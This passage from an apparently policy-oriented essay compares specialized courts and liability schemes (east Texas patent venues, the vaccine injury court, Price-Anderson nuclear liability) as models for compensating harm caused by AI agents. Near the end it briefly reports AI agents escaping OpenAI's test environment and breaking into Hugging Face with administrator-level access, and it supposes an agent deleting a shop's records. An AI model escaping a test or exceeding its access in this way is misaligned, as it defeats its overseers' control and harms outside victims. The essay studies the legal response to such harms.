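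Forum selling fits the record better than capture. The judges acted first to attract cases, and there is little sign that patent owners influenced their appointment or threatened them. Some owners rented offices in east Texas, but they did so to try to satisfy the venue rules and keep their cases there. Samsung, a frequent defendant, paid for scholarships and an ice rink across the street from the Marshall courthouse, so the winning side was not the only one seeking local favor.

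A company accused of infringing a patent can sometimes sue first and ask a court to declare that it does not infringe or that the patent is invalid. Klerman and Reilly found 37 such suits from 2012 and 2013 in which every patent owner had its main office in the Eastern District. The accused companies filed only two of them there, while patent owners brought a quarter of all infringement suits there. If the district's appeal was its speed, predictability and expertise, as its defenders say, accused companies should have liked it too. This difference in filing is probably the best evidence that the district favored patent owners, although a company may avoid its opponent's home town whatever the judges are like.

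The evidence on outcomes is more mixed. One study of final decisions found no significant advantage for patent owners in the Eastern District, but a broader study that also counted denied motions for summary judgment found one. In Waco, owners won 11 of 21 jury trials (52 percent) through May 2023, below the 61 percent that Klerman and Reilly give for the country in earlier years. Procedures can favor owners even where verdicts do not, because the pressure to settle comes before any verdict.

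Albright also has defenders. One patent lawyer said in IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026) that Albright tried to reach "a legally correct and just result". In Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases*, another praised him for setting clear procedures and encouraging younger lawyers to take real roles at trial. Both benefits are compatible with forum selling, and a court could provide them without letting one side pick the judge.

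A Jotwell review of Klerman and Reilly's article raises a better objection, that lawmakers may respond to a local problem with changes that are too broad. Most districts never competed for patent cases, and the Eastern District of Virginia, which attracted them in the 1990s, discouraged them when its docket slowed. But *Forum Selling Abroad*, by Bechtold, Frankenreiter and Klerman, describes German judges who compete for patent cases in much the same way as judges in Texas, under venue rules that also leave the choice of court almost entirely to the claimant.

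Anderson proposes stricter venue rules and random assignment of judges. The return of patent cases from Waco to Marshall suggests that random assignment has to be national. Venue would be a harder question for AI agents than for patents, because one faulty agent could damage computers in every district on the same day. If claimants could sue in any district where a computer was damaged, they would have nearly as much choice as patent owners had before 2017.

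### A cheaper forum at the Patent Office

A company accused of infringement can also challenge a patent's validity before a board at the Patent Office, through a procedure that Congress expanded in 2011. This is quicker and cheaper than a jury trial, and the board became the main forum for such disputes. Lemley cites figures showing that it resolved 4,053 cases from 2021 to 2023, while trial courts resolved 1,086 patent cases. He puts the board's invalidation rate at 42 percent, about the same as the courts', although patent owners called the board a "death squad".

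The board lost its role without any change in the statute. Since February 2025 the agency's leaders have refused nearly 75 percent of petitions without considering their merits, by Lemley's account, and the director, John Squires, now decides which challenges may proceed. Lemley is a fierce critic who considers much of this illegal. Squires told a House hearing in March 2026 that companies can challenge patents at the agency in other ways, including a re-examination procedure that he called quicker and nearly as effective, according to ip fray's *U.S. district court patent infringement cases peaked in 2025* (2026).

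An accused company that loses this route has to contest validity in the court the patent owner chose, which makes Marshall more attractive to owners. An AI tribunal inside an agency could face the same kind of change unless its statute gave claimants a right to a hearing.

### When is a case a patent case?

Only federal courts can hear cases that "arise under" patent law, so people litigate over which cases do. Vernon Minton developed a securities-trading system and leased it to a brokerage more than a year before he applied for a patent. He later sued for infringement, but the trial court held the patent invalid because of the lease. Minton argued that the lease was part of testing, which can be an exception, but his lawyers raised this too late.

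Minton then sued his lawyers for malpractice in a Texas state court and lost again, because the court agreed with them that the testing argument would have failed anyway. On appeal, he argued that the state court he had chosen had no power to hear the case. The suit belonged in federal court, he said, because whether his lawyers' mistake had harmed him depended on patent law. A Texas appeals court disagreed, but the Texas Supreme Court agreed with him.

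In *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously sent the dispute back to the state courts. A state-law claim belongs in federal court only if it necessarily raises a disputed federal question that matters to the federal system as a whole, and if hearing it there would not upset the division of work between federal and state courts. Minton's question mattered only to him and his lawyers, because the patent would stay invalid whatever the answer. Orrick's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Legal Malpractice Claims Do Not "Arise Under"...* (2013) reports that the decision overturned a line of Federal Circuit rulings that had placed such malpractice cases in the federal courts. By then, three courts had ruled on whether the case belonged in state or federal court, and none of those rulings helped decide whether the lawyers had been careless.

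Any exclusive court needs such a boundary, and disputes over what counts as a nuclear incident have raised the same problem. Suppose Congress gave one federal court every claim for harm by an AI agent, and the Texas shop's insurer refused to pay because its policy excluded damage by autonomous software. The shop's claim would be an ordinary contract claim under Texas law, but the judge would have to decide whether an agent had caused the damage. Under the reasoning in *Gunn*, the case would probably stay in state court. A generalist judge would then have to decide what an AI agent is, and the specialized court might have no power to correct that decision.

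## The US vaccine court

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, often called the vaccine court, changed both who decides claims and what claimants have to prove. The Commerce Court and the Federal Circuit changed which judges decided a dispute, but the parties still had to prove an ordinary legal claim. In the vaccine court, claimants must show that a vaccine probably caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. The program has taken claims since 1988, so its long record can be compared with what Congress promised.

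Congress created the vaccine court because manufacturers were leaving the market. The Stanford law professor Nora Engstrom reports in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015) that people filed 24 vaccine-injury suits in 1980 and 144 in 1985. The wholesale price of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, rose by more than 6,000 percent between 1970 and 1987. By 1986 the number of companies making the vaccine had fallen from eight to two.

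Parents were unhappy with the courts too. Many lost because they could not prove that the vaccine had caused the injury, or even which company had made the dose. Some plaintiffs' lawyers suspected the companies of exaggerating the shortage to win legal protection, and Engstrom does not rule that out.

### The bargain of 1986

A trust fund pays the awards, and a tax on each vaccine dose finances the fund. The tax is 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25.

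*The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes the procedure. The claimant files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. Medical staff at the health department review the records, and Justice Department lawyers defend the case. A special master, who works much like a judge, then decides it. There are at most eight special masters and they hear only vaccine cases, so judge concentration and case concentration are both high. The court's judges appoint them for four-year terms. Appeals eventually go to the Federal Circuit, which also hears patent appeals.

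A table in the federal regulations lists the covered vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and the period within which symptoms must begin. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove otherwise. For any other injury, the claimant must show a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

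Suppose an electrician develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that usually passes, two weeks after a flu shot. The table lists this syndrome for flu vaccines if it begins 3 to 42 days after the shot, so he doesn't have to prove that the shot caused it. If he lost $70,000 in wages, has $40,000 in uninsured medical bills and gets $180,000 for pain and suffering, the fund pays him $290,000. It also pays his lawyer, who may not charge him extra. Lawyers can collect fees even when they lose, if they brought the petition in good faith and on a reasonable basis.

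Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and set a flat payment of $250,000 for a death. It has never raised either figure. Each would have to be roughly $750,000 today to keep its 1986 value.

Almost nobody can sue a manufacturer over a covered vaccine without going through the program first. The claimant can then accept the judgment and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and sue in an ordinary court. A claimant can also withdraw and sue if the special master hasn't decided within 240 days.

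### One family's claim, from 1995 to 2011

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP vaccination in April 1992, when she was six months old. Her doctors diagnosed a lasting seizure disorder. A month before her parents filed a petition in April 1995, the health department removed that disorder from the vaccine injury table. Her parents could no longer rely on the presumption that the vaccine had caused it, and the special master rejected the claim. The program paid $126,800 in legal fees and costs but no compensation to the family.

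The parents rejected the judgment and sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, in a Pennsylvania state court in 2005. Wyeth removed the case to federal court. The 1986 act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable", but the parents argued that Wyeth could have avoided this one by selling a version of the vaccine with a safer design.

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody responsible for making manufacturers improve their designs. The family had spent almost 16 years in two systems without receiving compensation.

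A claimant who leaves the program can still allege that a manufacturer made a defective batch or gave inadequate warnings. But courts presume that a warning was adequate if it met federal standards, and the manufacturer has to warn doctors but not patients. Punitive damages require fraud or similar wrongdoing.

### Claimants who leave early

For decades, few people used their right to leave the program. Before 2011, according to Engstrom, fewer than 0.5 percent of successful claimants turned down their awards to sue. CRS's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that a growing number of claimants now withdraw after 240 days. It also reports that hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), and that most of them went through the program first.

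A mother named Bostic filed a claim in the vaccine court in 2022 to cover her son's medical bills, according to KFF Health News. A law firm then referred her to Andrew Downing, who has represented hundreds of people in that court. *Vaccine court lawyer now advises RFK on overhaul* (The Charlotte Post, 2026) reports that the government paid Downing $445 an hour for the case. Bostic feels he steered the family away from the vaccine court and toward a lawsuit against the manufacturer. The court dismissed her claim, and three years after filing she had received nothing for her son, who is now 18 and in severe pain. Downing declined to comment to KFF Health News.

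The payment rules may encourage lawyers to leave the program early and sue in ordinary courts. The program pays them by the hour, but in an ordinary injury suit they usually take a share of the award, which may pay them much more. Special masters have responded by refusing some fees. In a Gardasil case, the chief special master rejected a request for more than $10,000 from a lawyer who had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. The petition in that case stated that the lawyer had not yet reviewed the medical records for evidence supporting the claim.

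Leaving the vaccine court has not helped the Gardasil claimants so far. In March 2025 the federal judge overseeing their grouped cases ruled for Merck, holding that federal law preempted the main claims about its warnings. The claimants appealed.

### Slower and less consistent than Congress promised

Congress wanted decisions within 240 days. As CRS notes, a 2014 government audit found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Thousands of autism claims had slowed the system, but the others still averaged three and a half years. According to American Action Forum, the average by March 2026 was two to three years, at least three times what Congress intended. Engstrom adds that calculating the payment often takes another year or two after the claimant has won.

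Results also depend on which special master decides the claim. Engstrom cites a 1999 analysis by Derry Ridgway of 786 claims. Among special masters who decided more than 50 claims, the share of claimants who won ranged from 32.8 to 65.8 percent, although the court usually assigns cases at random. Success rates varied similarly among claimants' lawyers, from 37.9 to 72 percent, but lawyers choose their clients, so that variation is weaker evidence about the court. The data are old, and some of the gap between special masters could come from differences in the injuries they considered. Still, Gary Golkiewicz, chief special master for more than two decades, complained that similar claimants got different results.

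Congress hoped that the proceedings would be less adversarial than a lawsuit. It limited discovery, relaxed the rules of evidence and encouraged special masters to question witnesses and hire neutral experts. Special masters rarely hire such experts, and none of those interviewed for a Federal Judicial Center study that Engstrom cites had ever appointed one. The claimant and the government therefore bring their own experts, who argue over causation much as they would in an ordinary court, a result that Golkiewicz called "the antithesis of Congress's desire for the Program".

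Engstrom attributes the court's problems both to how people behave and to the kind of question the special masters have to answer. Even when nobody has to prove fault, the special masters must still decide causation, which is often the hardest part of a case. The Vaccine Injury Table makes causation easy to decide for some injuries, but the parties still fight over injuries outside the table and over which injuries it covers.

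The law professor Dorit Reiss (2015) replied to Engstrom in *“A Dose of Reality” Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP*. Reiss praises the research but objects to the statement that the program "stumbled". Opponents of vaccination were already using Engstrom's article to argue for sending claims back to the state courts. Reiss thinks the program is imperfect but has not failed, and that returning claims to the state courts would make things harder for people with valid claims and endanger the vaccine supply.

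Engstrom's own evidence supports much of this. She writes that cases in the program often take longer than ordinary injury suits, but concedes that she can rarely show it does worse than the courts on similar claims. The electrician with Guillain-Barré syndrome is clearly better off in the program, because in court he would have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. Her findings are more useful as a warning to legislators who expect a specialized tribunal to be quick just because a statute sets a deadline.

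By January 2026 the program had decided 25,652 petitions, compensated 12,588 of them (49 percent), and paid out roughly $5.5 billion, according to American Action Forum. About 60 percent of the awards came from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine had caused the injury, so the number of compensated petitions is not a count of proven vaccine injuries.

Claimants filed 1,301 petitions in the 2025 fiscal year, 62 percent more than ten years earlier, and more than 3,400 were pending at year's end, according to CRS. That is over 400 for each special master. Congress could raise the limit of eight special masters, which would probably speed up decisions more than another deadline would.

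### Who controls the table

The health secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them by regulation. Because the table determines who gets the presumption, a secretary can change the outcome of many cases without appointing any special masters. Hannah Bruesewitz's parents lost the presumption this way. In 2017 the department added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections. It issued a rule to remove them in January 2021 but later withdrew it. According to slides from HRSA (2025), the agency that runs the program, these shoulder injuries and Guillain-Barré syndrome now make up a large majority of the claims that rely on the table.

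Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. He told CBS News that he would like to "expand the table". A petition asks his department to add more than 300 injuries to it and threatens a lawsuit if the department refuses. News reports have speculated that he might add autism, although in test cases three special masters found no link between vaccines and autism, and eight more federal judges upheld their decisions.

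Adding autism to the program's list of presumed vaccine injuries would contradict those rulings. More than 5,000 families brought autism claims in the 2000s. Awarding $1 million to each of 5,000 families would cost $5 billion, nearly as much as the program has paid in its history.

Kennedy had not changed the table by spring 2026, but he had changed much around it:

- In June 2025 the department gave Downing's law firm a contract, without competing bids, to advise on an overhaul of the program. The contract has grown to $410,000, according to The Charlotte Post, and Downing is now a senior adviser to Kennedy.
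- Kennedy also dismissed every member of the committee that recommends vaccines for routine use, which affects which vaccines the program can cover. After a court struck down his replacements, the department adopted rules that let him handpick members, as Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Lays Groundwork to Rebuild Weakened Vaccine Committee* (2026) reports.
- In October 2026 the department announced a new clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*. Paying for reports will probably produce more of them, whether or not vaccines cause more injuries.

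None of this proves that the court has been captured. The special masters' decisions have not visibly shifted, and some of these changes could improve a slow program. Supporters also accuse the old advisory committees of being too close to the vaccine industry. But a lawyer who represented claimants now advises the official who writes the table, and this kind of influence should be watched. The pressure here comes from the industry's opponents rather than, as people usually fear, from the industry itself.

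The act requires the secretary to consult an advisory commission and allow 180 days for public comment before changing the table, and opponents can then challenge the change in court. The act offers less protection against a secretary who pays doubtful claims without changing the table. This could happen because the secretary is also the defendant in every case, and if the government does not contest causation, the special master moves straight to deciding the amount of compensation.

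### People the program turns away

A claimant has three years from the first symptom to file. A claim for a death must be filed within two years of the death and within four years of the first symptom. The injury must have lasted more than six months, led to a hospital stay with surgery, or caused death.

Missing the deadline can bar a person from both the vaccine court and the ordinary courts. The special master dismissed the petitions of three people who wanted to sue Merck because they had filed too late. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the mid-Atlantic region, held that nobody can sue without first filing a timely petition, and that an ordinary trial court cannot reconsider whether the petition was timely, which left the three with no forum that would examine their injuries.

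People whose injuries are not in the table can still file, but they have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. This may be hard for those with a rare or newly discovered side effect, because the studies they need might not exist by the deadline.

The largest gap concerns covid vaccines. Claims over them go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress designed for emergencies such as pandemics and bioterrorism.

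| | Vaccine court | Covid countermeasures program |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters in a court | Staff at the health department |
| Time to file | Three years from first symptom | One year from the vaccination |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyer's fees | Paid by the fund, usually even after a loss | Not paid |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |

The covid program is also much stingier in practice. By mid-2024, more than three years after the first vaccinations, it had paid fewer than 20 claims over covid vaccines. Almost 11,000 people had filed such claims by March 2026. They can sue the manufacturer only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Congress would have to tax covid vaccines to move them into the vaccine court.

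The department planned to propose a table of presumed covid injuries in November 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. Richard Hughes IV, a health lawyer, saw value in having a table but warned that Kennedy might adopt a scientifically unsound one and argue that no court could review it. The Biden administration had put the idea on the federal agenda in 2023, before Kennedy's tenure, according to AMGA (2026), an association of medical groups. The table could help people with myocarditis, a heart inflammation that the covid vaccines occasionally cause, but could also pay people for injuries the vaccines did not cause.

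### A no-fault scheme for harm by AI

In 2025 Tran proposed a state-backed no-fault scheme for people harmed by AI systems in regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes but leaves the participating companies liable for damage to outsiders, so a victim still has to sue.

Sandboxes are a sensible place to start. The regulator knows which systems are being tested and who runs them, and can require logs as a condition of entry. The state also has a good reason to pay, because it allowed the test. But a scheme limited to sandboxes would not cover most of the harms in earlier sections. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own test environment rather than a regulator's sandbox, and most other agents are already on sale.

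A wider scheme would need substitutes for the things that make vaccine claims manageable:

| Vaccine program | Possible equivalent for an agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed vaccine | A registered agent and model version | Deployers change its tools and permissions |
| A dose on a known date | A logged session | The victim rarely holds the log |
| Medical records | Records from the damaged computer | A small business may keep few |
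| A listed injury | A listed event, such as deleted files | A human attacker can cause the same damage |
| A tax per dose | A charge per task or subscription | Some users run free models on their own computers |

Causation could be easier to prove for agents than for vaccines. Seizures also occur in unvaccinated children, so a special master has to weigh medical theories about whether a vaccine caused a particular child's seizures. If a log shows that an agent sent the command to delete the Texas shop's records, there is little room to dispute that the agent caused the loss.

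A table of presumed events would therefore be most useful when the log is missing. The scheme could presume that an agent caused the damage if it had access to the shop's system at the time and the deployer could not produce the log. The Canadian tribunal drew a similar inference against Air Canada, but the table would make it a fixed rule. Whoever wrote the rule would have the same power as the health secretary. The table would also need frequent revision because agents change within months, and a product might no longer be in use by the end of a 180-day comment period.

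Funding is harder to estimate. The vaccine program compensates about one person per million doses, so even the minimum tax of 75 cents a dose raises $750,000 for each person compensated. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents. If a fund charged one cent per task and one task in 100,000 caused a qualifying loss, it would have $1,000 for each loss. That would cover an unwanted box of eggs but not the shop's $90,000. Larger losses would need a higher charge, a cap or pooled industry insurance like that of nuclear operators.

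The vaccine program's flat charge also weakens manufacturers' incentive to prevent injuries, because a manufacturer pays no more when claimants win. Manufacturers also take no part in the proceedings. This is tolerable for vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration reviews each one before it goes on sale, but most agents reach customers without comparable approval. An AI fund could charge developers more if their agents caused more losses. But Engstrom, discussing similar plans for medical malpractice, points out that doctors and hospitals with a financial stake in the result would have more reason to fight each claim.

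Fraud would be a greater risk than it is with vaccines. Few people would injure themselves with a vaccine for money, but a business could tell its own agent to delete worthless files and then claim compensation for them. Limiting the fund to outsiders, such as the shop, would remove much of the risk. Users who chose the agent could rely on their contracts and on card disputes.

The case for giving AI developers immunity in return is weak. Congress protected vaccine manufacturers when only two companies still made the DTP vaccine, and there is no similar sign that lawsuits are driving AI developers out of business. A fund could pay victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, without removing the developer's liability. The fund could not order a developer to change how it tests agents, so a court would still have to hear requests for such orders, like those in the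 two San Francisco cases.

No-fault compensation would help most where nobody can identify the principal. Parents who could not tell which company had made a dose often lost in court, but the maker's identity does not matter in the vaccine program, because the government is always the defendant. An AI fund could also compensate a business that knows an agent damaged its records but not whose agent it was. The business would still have to show that the intruder was an agent and not a person. Accepting weak evidence of this would make the fund a general insurer against hacking, while demanding strong evidence would exclude many of the victims who had nobody else to sue.

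## Nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act

A reactor accident could harm thousands of people on the same day and cost more than the company responsible is worth. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to prepare for such an accident. The Act requires nuclear plant owners to buy insurance, requires all of them to contribute after a serious accident, limits their total liability, and lets defendants move every claim to one federal court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to the development of advanced AI among the industries it examines.

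In the mid-1950s, insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per plant, and utilities would not build reactors that might bankrupt them. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress limited the utilities' liability to that amount and promised up to $500 million of government money on top. According to *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* (Dobbins, 2019), a senator and a congressional staff director chose $500 million as the "halfway point between zero and a billion dollars". A government study published the year the Act passed estimated that property damage alone could reach $7 billion.

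### Who pays after an accident

In 1975 Congress replaced most of the government's money with a pool paid for by the industry. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge is possible after that. The insurance, the pool and the surcharge total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

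Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. Reactor owners cover the remaining $4.5 billion by paying about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors, and the charge is the same for the reactor that failed. The Act limits each reactor's payment to $24.7 million a year, so the pool would take two years to collect the money. The regulator can ask Congress to advance the money in the meantime.

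If the damage came to $20 billion, the last $3.7 billion would have no guaranteed source. Congress has promised to do whatever it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation". The Supreme Court relied partly on that promise when it upheld the liability limit in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), but Dobbins thinks no court would force Congress to keep it. Meanwhile, a judge would have to ration the available money. Once the court finds that claims may exceed the limit, nobody can pay out more than 15 percent of the limit without the court's approval, and the plan for distributing the rest must set money aside for illnesses that appear years later.

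The Act channels the cost of an accident to the operators. Victims can still sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's coverage extends to anyone else who may be liable, so the same insurance pays. Many other countries go further and allow suits only against the operator.

### One federal court and fifty state laws

Since 1988, the federal trial court in the district where a nuclear incident takes place has had jurisdiction over every resulting claim, whatever the amount and wherever the parties live. Victims may also sue in state court, but the defendant or the government can move the case to that federal court, so its jurisdiction is close to exclusive in practice.

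Ordinary federal judges hear the cases. If the caseload is heavy, the court can appoint a panel of judges to group similar claims, decide which should go first and assign them. The Act concentrates cases in one court without reserving them for a small, fixed group of judges, which avoids some of the problems of the older specialized courts. The industry has no permanent bench to influence before an accident, and claimants cannot shop for a friendly district as patent owners did.

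The court applies the law of the state where the incident occurred, unless that law conflicts with the Act. But a 1994 litigation report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an appeals ruling that federal safety regulations alone define an operator's duty of care. State law still governs questions such as what counts as a nuisance.

Congress created this arrangement by declaring that any such suit "arises under" the Act, even if state law supplies every rule that decides it. Dobbins calls this "little more than a naked power grab" and doubts that the Constitution allows it. Two federal appeals courts have upheld it because the claims belong to a larger federal scheme for nuclear power. Congress could try the same approach for AI agents, but the constitutional argument for it would be weaker without a comparable federal scheme.

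For the worst accidents, the Act can also remove the need to prove fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" if substantial radiation has left the site and has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage. Operators then lose most of their defenses, including the defense that they were careful. No court can review the NRC's decision on whether to make the declaration.

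### Three Mile Island

The Act's largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. The families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a group claim for economic losses.

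Altogether, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million that the first layer then provided. They paid the plant's operator far more, about $300 million under its property policy, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. No US accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the industry would pay into it.

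The personal-injury suits went much more slowly, partly because the parties disputed which court should hear them. Until 1988 the one-court rule covered only extraordinary nuclear occurrences, and the NRC had decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not one. The federal appeals court for the region ruled in 1984 and 1986 that injury claims from the accident did not belong in federal court. Congress then extended the rule to every nuclear incident, including cases already pending. A trial judge found the change unconstitutional, but the appeals court reversed that ruling in 1991, twelve years after the accident.

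About 2,000 people claimed that radiation from the plant had made them ill. In 1996 Judge Sylvia Rambo dismissed all the cases after ten test claimants could not show with admissible evidence that they had received a harmful dose. The appeals court upheld her ruling against the ten in 1999 but revived the other claims, because those claimants had never agreed to accept the result of the test cases. They later gave up without a trial, and the litigation ended in 2003. Even an NRC declaration would not have helped them, because it removes the need to prove fault but not causation. The vaccine program, by contrast, presumes causation for the injuries listed in its table.

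### Twenty-six years over a "nuclear incident"

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made parts for nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical and later Rockwell ran it for the government. The Act also covers such contractors, but the Energy Department pays in place of the industry pool. The FBI raided the plant in 1989 and found that workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years. Nearby landowners sued in January 1990. They won a jury verdict in 2006, and in 2008 the judge ordered the companies to pay about $925 million. More than half of that was interest that had built up because the case took so long.

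The Act applies only to a "nuclear incident", which must cause injury, illness, death, property damage or loss of use of property. In 2010 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and nearby states, threw out an award to property owners in the Rocky Flats class action, ruling that the trial judge had explained this requirement too loosely to the jury. The "mere presence" of plutonium in the soil was not damage, according to Jenner & Block's *Tenth Circuit Overturns Rocky Flats Class Action Property Owner Award* (2010). The court also found no proven loss of use, because the owners' experts had testified that any exposure adds some risk but had not estimated how much.

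Dow and Rockwell had won by arguing for a narrow reading of the Price-Anderson Act, which protects them. The landowners then changed their position too, a move that Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, later called "judicial jiu-jitsu". They accepted that they couldn't prove a nuclear incident and asked for judgment on their Colorado nuisance claim alone. The companies replied that the Act barred that claim too, even though they had just persuaded the court that the owners had not proved an event the Act covers. The trial judge agreed with the companies, but in 2015 the Tenth Circuit disagreed in an opinion by Gorsuch.

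The companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case but settled in May 2016 for $375 million, according to Rockwell Automation's *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016). CBS News' *Rocky Flats Reaches $375 Million Settlement* reports that many of the 15,000 people involved had died by the time the case ended. The claims administrator, Kroll, was still sending out money in December 2018.

Because of the settlement, the Supreme Court never decided what happens to a claim that falls short of a nuclear incident. In Colorado, the claimant can still sue under state law. In a Texas case, a majority of the Fifth Circuit (2011) held that such claims fail. Pillsbury describes another case in which the claimants said from the start that they were not relying on the Act. The defendants used the Act to move the case to federal court, and the judge then dismissed it because the claimants had disclaimed the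 Act. If a threshold is badly drafted, people whose harm is real but too slight for the special scheme may therefore lose their ordinary claim as well.

### Is the limit a subsidy?

Critics say the liability limit is a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them. The 2011 Fukushima accident involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion. A study for the Energy Department, which Dobbins cites, found the subsidy's value highly uncertain but estimated that by 2005 it was worth at least as much as the government's research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972.

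Supporters of the Act reply that unlimited liability would be worth little against a bankrupt company. Without the Act, they say, victims would depend on one utility's assets and wait longer for compensation. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), written for nuclear contractors, makes the same case and adds that Congress can always provide more compensation.

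This reply justifies compulsory insurance and the shared pool better than it justifies the limit on liability. Congress could keep both and still let victims claim the responsible operator's remaining assets, as Japan and Germany do. The separate argument for the limit is that nobody would build reactors without it. That was plausible in 1957, when insurers offered $60 million in coverage. The industry still makes this argument, but it is hard to test while the limit is in force.

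### Trout's proposal for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) adapts the nuclear approach to developers of the most advanced AI models. A special rule would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Trout leaves the exact test open but suggests that it might include a sum of money, certain technical failures, certain kinds of threat (such as biological weapons), and harm to certain targets (such as critical infrastructure).

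The developer's liability to outsiders would be strict, exclusive and limited. Strict liability means that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Exclusive liability means that they could sue only the developer, not a business that had deployed the model. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent a catastrophe at the lowest cost, and that users have less control as models become more autonomous. Having one defendant also reduces litigation and means that several insurers don't have to cover the same event. The cap on liability would keep insurance premiums affordable. Trout would set it well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make them more careful.

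Developers would also have to carry insurance, mainly because they could not pay for a catastrophe. A company with $5 billion loses all of it whether it causes $5 billion of harm or $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to guard against the larger disaster. A yearly premium makes it pay for some of that risk in advance. The requirement would also restrain the companies that most underestimate the danger, and Trout expects those companies to be among the most successful. But compulsory insurance cannot replace liability, because insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, as the Institute for Law & AI (2025) pointed out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

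Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators, as they do in the nuclear industry, where they inspect plants and share recommendations. The industry's safety institute once showed a utility's board warnings that the company had ignored, which led to the chief executive's removal. Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI risks, recommends in a later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refuse, the government could require coverage and make insurers offer it through a joint pool.

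Commentators disagree about whether insurers can price these risks. Trout notes that nuclear insurers once put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor each year, which turned out to be roughly right. The government's estimate was 1 in 20,000. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout is answering, doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in a way that makes developers safer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* adds that insurers have no stable record of losses, and that losses from one catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital. Trout concedes that AI changes quickly but says that testing a live model is far cheaper than testing a reactor.

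The size of the pool is a harder problem. The nuclear industry raises $15 billion from 95 reactors. If only five AI developers were large enough to join a pool, each would have to promise $3 billion to match that sum, or $40 billion to reach $200 billion. The developers might also all lose the ability to pay at once, because an AI catastrophe could frighten investors away from every one of them. After a reactor accident, most other reactors would probably keep selling electricity. The government would probably have to cover the largest losses from AI, as it did for nuclear power before 1975.

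### Would the July 2026 intrusion have counted?

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful borderline case. Someone applying Trout's possible criteria on July 12, when the agents already had administrator-level access, would have had little to go on:

| Possible criterion | On July 12 | With later information |
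|---|---|---|
| Losses above a set sum | No estimate | Apparently still no public total |
| A listed technical failure, such as escape from a test | Evidence only inside OpenAI | Met |
| A listed kind of threat | Depends on whether the list includes cyberattacks | Unchanged |
| Harm to critical infrastructure | Depends on whether a host of AI models counts | Still arguable |

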